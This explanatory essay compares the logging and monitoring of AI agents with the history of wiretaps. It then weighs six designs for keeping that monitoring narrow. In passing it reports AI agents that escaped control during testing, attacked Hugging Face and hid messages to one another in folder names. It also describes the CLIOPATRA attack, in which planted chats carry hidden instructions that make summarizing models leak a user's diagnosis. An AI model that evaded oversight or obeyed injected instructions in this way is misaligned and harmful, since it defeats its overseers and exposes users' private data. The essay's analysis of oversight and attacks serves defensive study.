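California sued OpenAI on November 16. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta accused the company of misleading and endangering the public by developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified, and pointed to its detailed published reports.

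According to Xinhua, California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger to the public. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, restitution, and any profits from the alleged violations. None of these remedies would directly require longer record-keeping. But California also alleges that OpenAI failed to monitor its experiments adequately, and an order to fix that could require more monitoring, and probably more logs.

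Records may also decide part of the case. California alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The court will need whatever records OpenAI kept from the tests to determine which incidents belong in that count and how serious each one was.

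## Whether the wiretap record applies to AI agents, and what could keep monitoring narrow

The history of Carnivore and NSA's programs suggests a general argument about the monitoring of AI agents:

1. Equipment that can filter narrowly can also record widely.
2. Monitoring therefore stays narrow mainly because of supports outside the equipment, such as the cost of storage, legal rules and outside scrutiny.
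3. These supports weaken over time.
4. Operators gain from keeping more data.
5. The monitoring of AI agents has all of these features.

If the premises are true, the monitoring of AI agents will tend to widen. This is a claim about pressure to widen, so whether one company keeps or breaks its promise to keep monitoring narrow doesn't settle it.

### How installed equipment lowers the cost of the next step

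Monitoring can widen without anybody changing their mind. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, Volokh (2003) imagined a city voting on street cameras that would have no face recognition and would record over their tapes every 24 hours. In his example, 20 percent of voters oppose any cameras, 20 percent want only this limited plan, and 60 percent would also like face recognition and permanent storage. But 30 percent of the voters who like cameras think they cost too much.

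The limited plan passes with 56 percent of the vote, while the broader plan would have lost with 42 percent. Once the city has paid for the cameras, the broader plan costs little extra, so the people who objected to the cost now support it and it passes with 60 percent. By voting for the limited plan, the people who wanted only that plan helped to pass the broader one, the result they most opposed.

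Similarly, an FBI agent could widen Carnivore's filter by changing a setting. Widening the use of an AI agent's logs may be even easier, because a company that stores prompts to fix faults can search them for another purpose with a single query. The company also doesn't have to persuade voters, although its customers can leave.

Volokh said that a constitutional barrier, or cameras that would be very expensive to convert, could keep a limited camera plan from growing into a broader one. He added that a barrier can make the limited plan easier to accept, because people who fear the broader plan no longer have to oppose both. Similarly, some businesses that objected to Anthropic's 30-day retention might have accepted it if they had been sure that nobody could use the logs except to catch attacks.

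Cheap storage also makes keeping data the default. When disks cost almost nothing, nobody has to justify keeping data, and storing all of it takes less effort than sorting through it, so the data stay unless a rule requires deletion. Automated alerts add another reason to keep data, because a person who receives one will want to see what happened before and after it.

Some widening is also hard to notice. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) uses the term "function creep" for an "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore disputable change in what a data-processing system does. Each step looks like more of the same, but the system ends up doing a different job. The AI Now Institute gives the example of a system that controls workers' access to company grounds, which the employer later uses to track attendance.

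Anthropic's changes to its retention periods would hardly count as function creep, because the company announced them and customers could object. A better example would be an employer that collected agent logs to investigate security incidents and gradually began using them to rate its staff. Function creep is therefore only one kind of drift, but the one outsiders are least likely to notice.

### How well the premises hold

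Carnivore ran on an ordinary PC, so only its settings limited it to one suspect's email. But designers can leave out the ability to record widely, as the makers of old pen registers did. Apple has tried to do this on the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for its phones and computers. In *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promised to keep no user data after answering a request, "including via logging or for debugging." Gruber (2024) quotes Apple as saying that the servers have no general-purpose logging mechanism and no remote shell, a tool engineers use to work inside a running machine. Apple could still write software that recorded more, but it would have to build and release a new version.

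Zero data retention depends heavily on outside supports, because customers usually cannot check whether a provider is storing their data. McDaniel (2026), in *Dragos Canary Study*, reported that Dragos sent nearly 2 million bait prompts to AI providers as a test. It exposed breaches at three of them, and thieves tried out stolen Amazon cloud keys within hours. McDaniel concluded that zero data retention was "a promise, not a control." GitGuardian, which published the article, sells software that detects exposed secrets, so it stood to benefit from this conclusion. An intruder might also have copied the prompts as they arrived, so the breaches do not prove that the providers kept data they had promised to discard. Still, customers would have to plant bait to detect such leaks, which suggests that outside scrutiny is weak.

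The general claim that the supports for narrow monitoring weaken is false, and it is the least reliable part of the argument. Storage did become far cheaper between 2000 and 2026, but rules moved in both directions. NSA shortened its retention of upstream data from five years to two, while the EU AI Act will require companies to keep some logs for at least six months. Scrutiny of the FBI declined after Carnivore, but scrutiny of NSA increased after the Snowden leak.

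Companies that run AI agents probably gain more from keeping data than the FBI did. Carol's message to Dan was useless to an investigator interested in Adam, but a company can learn something from almost any agent's work. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes recorded runs as the foundation for diagnosing failures. It also discusses Agent Workflow Memory, a method that turns past runs into reusable routines and makes agents more accurate.

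But logs are also a liability. *Soei* (2026) found strings that looked like passwords or access keys in the raw logs of 16 of 45 coding-agent sessions. People had typed only 44 of the 1,326 affected records. The rest were messages and tool calls in which the agents had repeated the strings. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a complete log is a high-value target because it may contain the whole task, the agent's reasoning and personal data. A company that considers the risk of theft, lawsuits and lost customers may decide to keep less.

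Monitoring AI agents resembles wiretapping in that storage is cheap and the monitoring is easy to widen. The more serious objections are about whether the two are alike in other ways.

### Five objections

Carnivore looks like a counterexample to the argument that narrow monitoring tends to widen. The FBI never installed it at every ISP, stopped using it in criminal cases, left more of the filtering to ISPs, and reported only thirteen uses of commercial tools in two years. The best reply is that the argument concerns monitoring in general rather than one device, and that, according to Paul Ohm, FBI agents later recorded all the traffic on a link. But the Justice Department denied this, and the move to ISPs probably narrowed what the FBI collected overall. The reply answers the counterexample but gives the argument little support. The clearest change after Carnivore was that outsiders could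 check less of the FBI's monitoring.

The NSA programs that ended are stronger counterevidence, and they show that drift is not inevitable. NSA gave up "about" collection and deleted years of records, although storage was cheap and the agency valued the intelligence. But NSA had to report its violations in the upstream program to a judge who could refuse to renew it. The bulk telephone program, which judges kept renewing, ended only after a leak and a new law. Most companies that keep agent logs do not need anyone's approval to continue.

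Large customers can sometimes impose limits instead, as they did when Anthropic backed away from its retention requirement. Consumers have much less bargaining power. Given this objection, the argument supports only a weaker claim, that monitoring tends to widen unless an outsider has both the information and the power to stop it.

Another fair objection is that many agent logs were never narrow. Wang et al. (2025), in *A Survey on AgentOps*, propose that developers record why an agent acted as well as what it did, including its internal state at each step. A company that openly keeps everything for 30 days breaks no promise by doing so. Such a company has little room to capture more, but it can more easily keep the logs longer or find new uses for them, as if the cameras in Volokh's example were already installed and the tapes already in storage. If the argument is right, we should therefore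 expect longer retention and new uses more than wider capture. Anthropic's extension of data retention from 30 days to five years for consumers who allowed training fits this prediction, though users could refuse.

A company watching its own service differs from the police watching strangers. The company has to process Adam's instructions to do what he asked, and it is responsible for what its agent does. It cannot arrest him, and he chose to use its service. These differences matter a great deal for whether the monitoring is justified, but less for whether it will widen. A wiretap order names a target and expires, while a company can often write its own terms and change them. Beth never chose the company. An employer may also be able to read the company's records, and a court can order the company to hand them over.

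The last objection to narrow monitoring is that people can't write a filter for a failure they haven't imagined. After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's first search for relevant transcripts missed most of what METR later found useful. A narrow log would have lost that material permanently.

People often need less data for a diagnosis than they think, which is part of what could keep monitoring narrow. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where the Evidence Lives*, using artificial business tasks in which, for example, an agent retrieved the wrong customer's records. An engineer diagnosing this error has to know that the records belong to somebody else, but not who either customer is. The researchers gave a diagnostic program several versions of each log and counted how often its repair produced the correct output. The table covers the 190 runs whose original output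 was wrong.

| Version of the log | Wrong outputs repaired, out of 190 |
|---|---|
| Complete log | 190 |
| Email addresses and similar identifiers removed by pattern matching | 120 |
| Counts, settings and other metadata only | 95 |
| Metadata plus comparisons, such as "none of these records belong to the requested customer" | 190 |

Pattern matching did badly on privacy too. It missed names in encoded text, and an attacker with a list of 32 possible customers could single out the right one in 225 of 240 runs. The version with comparisons fully protected the names against the same attack. But an attacker who knew how many records each customer had could identify the customer in 97 runs from the row counts alone. Removing certain counts stopped this, and the researchers' diagnostic program worked just as well without them.

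These results are encouraging for familiar faults, but Xu and colleagues chose the seven kinds of fault in advance and knew which comparisons would expose them. A separately written program succeeded in 39 of 42 faulty cases with the comparisons, and in all 42 with the complete log. Nobody could have prepared a comparison for agents that hid messages in folder names. The objection therefore succeeds for tests of powerful agents, where the logs contain few people's private data. For an agent that reads Adam's inbox, it is a reason to keep a full record for some time, but not to keep it indefinitely or let anyone search it for any purpose.

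### The case for searching everyone and revealing little

If software has to examine everybody's data, perhaps the law should focus on what the software reveals. *Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* (Bambauer, 2024) defends automated searches that meet two conditions. The software may show police a person's data only if the data match a specific crime so closely that the person very probably committed it, and it must withhold details irrelevant to that crime.

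Bambauer argued that such searches could protect innocent people better than ordinary police work does. In one bank robbery, investigators obtained anonymous location data for nineteen people who had been nearby. An hour of data ruled out sixteen of them and another hour ruled out two more, without the police questioning them or learning their names. Before that, the FBI had investigated one man because of a false tip from his former girlfriend, and another person for owning a similar car. The location search did not meet Bambauer's conditions, because investigators looked at innocent people's data, but it was probably less intrusive than those earlier investigations.

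A company could apply the same idea to AI agents by scanning all their work and showing staff only the runs with strong signs of an attack. This would suit known patterns, such as the use of a stolen password, but would be much less reliable for misbehavior that has no agreed pattern.

Bambauer worried that if nearly everyone breaks some law and penalties are harsh, officials who can use the searches to detect every offense can choose whom to punish. Bambauer therefore wanted courts to require evenhanded searches and allow arrests only for serious wrongdoing. Similarly, an employer that never read Beth's note could still use its agents' logs to find a small policy breach by any employee it wanted to dismiss.

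Her case also assumes that the filter works and nobody tampers with it. She agreed that tampering was a legitimate concern, but argued that automated searches may be easier to audit than witnesses and confessions. They can be easier to audit only if someone builds an audit trail, which the FBI did not do for Carnivore.

The two conditions also don't limit how long the system may store everybody else's data. Baltimore's police planned to keep 45 days of aerial footage and look at it only after a violent crime that the cameras had probably recorded. Civil liberties groups sued, and in 2021 a federal appeals court ruled against the program because of what police could learn from the footage, whatever the rules on using it. Bambauer thought the court had given too much weight to a theoretical possibility. But NSA analysts repeatedly searched data they were not allowed to search, so the court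 had good reason not to rely on a use limit alone.

### Six protective designs

Other designs could make limits harder to loosen. The table compares six of them, and many could work in combination.

| Design | Which premise it weakens | What investigators lose | What a legal hold can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard data at capture | Equipment can record widely | Anything nobody thought to keep | Nothing for data already discarded |
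| Save a short buffer only on a trigger | Operators gain from keeping more | Slow failures and those the trigger misses | Stop the operator from overwriting the buffer |
| Give another party the keys | Operators gain from keeping more | Speed, and sometimes access | Preserve the encrypted data, though reading them takes the keys |
| Release only aggregates | Operators gain from keeping more, if they delete the originals | Details of individual cases | Preserve any originals that still exist |
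| Let outsiders check the settings | Scrutiny weakens | Very little | Suspend deletion, though outsiders may notice |
| Require deletion by law | Rules weaken | Evidence of failures discovered late | Usually override the deletion date |

### Discarding data at capture

Oswal (2026), in *Separating Disclosure from Authorization*, describes a service that approves or blocks agents' actions and keeps a permanent record of its decisions. Suppose Adam's agent asks to email his colleague. Software inside the employer's own systems first computes a digest, a short mathematical fingerprint, of the complete request. It then decides what to send to the approval service:

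- The number of attachments goes through unchanged, because it does not identify anybody.
- The colleague's address becomes just the part after the @ sign, which is enough to enforce a rule against emailing outsiders.
- The subject line and text stay inside the employer's systems.

The approval service decides from these details and records its decision with the digest. If the employer has kept the email, an auditor can later recompute the digest and confirm that this was the email the agent asked to send. Someone who doesn't have the email can't read it from the digest, but could identify a very short, predictable one by trying many possibilities.

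The software also holds back any field that nobody has classified. Carnivore instead let data through when an agent left the email field empty, and Elastic's log does the same with new kinds of data.

This largely prevents the approval service from recording widely, but the employer can still keep whatever it likes, and a later version of the rules could send the service more. The rules can also contain mistakes. Oswal reports that one early rule for shortening file locations left in the identifier it was supposed to remove. The service also has to rely on the employer's software to compute the digest accurately. So far, the system is running only in a few private pilots.

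If a prompt injection made the agent send Beth's note to a stranger, the service's record would show an email to an outside domain but not its text, which the service never received. To read the text, an investigator would need the copy in Adam's outbox, which a legal hold could preserve.

Companies can also remove recognizable secrets just before saving a log. The system described in *Soei* did this, and its stored record contained none of the password-like strings found in the raw logs. Such a filter would probably not have helped Beth, whose note does not look like a password.

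### Saving a short buffer on a trigger

Some US cities use ShotSpotter microphones, which listen continuously but save sound long term only when it matches gunfire. A company could similarly keep a full record of only the last day of each agent's work, overwriting older material. If an agent used a stolen password or suddenly contacted hundreds of new websites, software would copy that day's record to permanent storage. For a company that runs 1,000 tasks a day, a trigger that fired on one task in a hundred would save 3,650 full records a year instead of 365,000.

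This gives operators less reason to keep everything, because they still get the records they are most likely to want. But investigators lose whatever the trigger misses. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had begun leaving messages for one another more than two months before OpenAI connected them to the attack, so a one-day buffer would have erased the early history.

A buffer is also easy to lengthen. In Volokh's street-camera example, voters replace a 24-hour buffer with a permanent archive. A company could make that change expensive by giving the recorder only enough memory for a day. But a legal hold could still require the company to copy the buffer before it was overwritten, much as the 2025 preservation order interrupted OpenAI's 30-day deletion.

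### Giving another party the keys

An operator can keep a full record without being able to read it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes software that encrypts the details of each agent action with a separate key. The software derives each action's key from a key for its batch, and each batch key from one master secret. An auditor investigating three actions out of a thousand receives three keys and cannot use them to work out the others.

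Each entry also includes a digest of the one before it, so altering an old entry breaks the chain. In tests on artificial workloads, the complete system detected every attempt to edit, delete or reorder entries, with no false alarms. It added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per action. But the recorder cannot detect an action that never reached it. By design, it also leaves out the model's reasoning, which METR found very useful in explaining the July attack.

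In this design, the operator still discloses the keys. Limiting the operator as well would require someone else to hold the master secret. Anthropic and OpenAI are taking a similar approach by letting business customers hold the keys to their own monitoring data. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that Anthropic released its version in public beta in November 2026.

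If the provider cannot read the data, it has much less to gain from keeping more of it. But investigators then depend on whoever holds the keys, who may be slow to respond or may be under suspicion. A legal hold would preserve the encrypted records, and a court could then order the key holder to decrypt them. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who obtains a batch key, for instance by subpoena, can read every action in that batch. Smaller batches would reduce how much each key exposes, but they would not help if the court demanded the master secret.

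### Releasing only aggregates

Many questions about AI agents concern groups rather than individuals, such as whether a certain kind of failure is becoming more common. Anthropic built a system called Clio, now Anthropic Insights, to answer such questions about chats. One AI model extracts each chat's topic and leaves out identifying details. The system then groups similar chats and discards small groups, for example those with fewer than 50 chats. Another model summarizes each remaining group, and a third checks the summaries for private information.

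*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) presents an attack that gets past all of these protections. The attacker knows the target's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn their disease. The attacker writes a chat that resembles the target's and hides instructions in it for the models that process it. If the minimum group size is 50, the attacker submits 49 copies. The group reaches the minimum only if the target's chat joins it, and the hidden instructions then make the summary reveal the disease.

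The researchers ran a local copy of Clio on invented medical chats mixed with real conversations. They extracted the medical history in up to 65 percent of cases, and their confident answers were almost always right. The attack succeeded less often when the system analyzed more chats. In August 2026, Anthropic described a pilot that gave outside researchers access to the system, and reported that independent testers could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues objected that the audit had not considered outsiders who plant chats, even though opening the system to more researchers gives more people a reason to plant them.

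*Urania* (2025) offers a stronger safeguard called differential privacy. It adds a measured amount of randomness so that the results would be almost as likely if any one person's data were missing, whatever the language models do. But a new kind of failure usually begins with a few cases, and a system that hides any one person's contribution will tend to hide rare failures too.

Aggregates limit what people see, but they don't limit capture or retention unless the operator also deletes the original chats. Investigators who have only the aggregates cannot tell why a particular agent sent Beth's note. If the originals still exist, a legal hold can require the company to keep them, and a court can order it to produce them, as one ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million chats.

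### Letting outsiders check the settings

The reviewers examined only one version of Carnivore, which the FBI later replaced. A better check would cover every version and continue while the system was in use. Apple has come closer to this than most companies. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that Apple's devices trust only servers running software that Apple has cryptographically approved. Apple also promises to publish that software for inspection and to give security researchers access to live servers in a research mode.

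In 2026, Apple extended this arrangement to Google's data centers, partly to run AI tasks that involve tools. Apple lists the approved hardware in a record that nobody can secretly change. It now has to protect users' data from Google's staff as well as its own. If Apple published every software version it approved, researchers could discover added logging, but they would still have to find it in a large and complicated system.

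Other checks can be automatic. *AudAgent* (2025) translates a privacy policy into rules, follows an agent's data while the agent works, and times retention periods such as 30 days. A timer can show when a company should have deleted the data, but somebody with access to the company's storage has to confirm that it did. Checks also have to compare the rules different parties use. Oswal's company once kept a second copy of its table of rules for users of another programming language, and the two copies came to differ. In its newer design, the employer's software reports which table it applied, so the service can detect a mismatch.

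Outside checks mainly address the weakening of scrutiny. They do little to hinder investigators, though attackers may learn from published code how to avoid detection. A company could publish its deletion rules but keep its attack signatures private. Outside checks could not stop a legal hold from suspending deletion, but they might let users find out sooner.

### Requiring deletion by law

A company can usually lengthen its own retention period by changing its terms, but if a statute sets the maximum, the company needs a change in the law to exceed it. A statutory limit is the nearest equivalent to the constitutional barrier in Volokh's example, though a legislature can repeal a statute much more easily than it can amend a constitution.

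Companies often resist deleting logs because they need to prove later what an agent was allowed to do. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a way to keep the proof and delete the content. Its log keeps a digest of each action and the decision to allow or block it, and stores the details in an encrypted part of the entry. When the retention period ends, the software erases the encrypted part and records the erasure. An auditor can still use the chain of digests to confirm that nobody altered the history. If Adam's agent had sent Beth's note, the company could erase the note and still prove that its software had allowed an email at that time. It would also have to erase the note from any backups.

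If investigators discover a failure after the deletion deadline, the recorded content will be gone. A legislature could allow longer retention for records of tests that used no real users' data, or of a particular incident under investigation, so that one late discovery would not become a reason to keep everything.

Deletion laws are especially vulnerable to legal holds. The 2025 order in the OpenAI case covered even data that privacy laws might require the company to delete. Title III goes further by requiring the government to keep wiretap recordings for ten years. A deletion law for agent logs would therefore have to state how it applies during a lawsuit. It could limit holds to named accounts, particular incidents or a random sample, and require a judge to renew them every few months. Courts would still have evidence, and most users' logs would be deleted on schedule.
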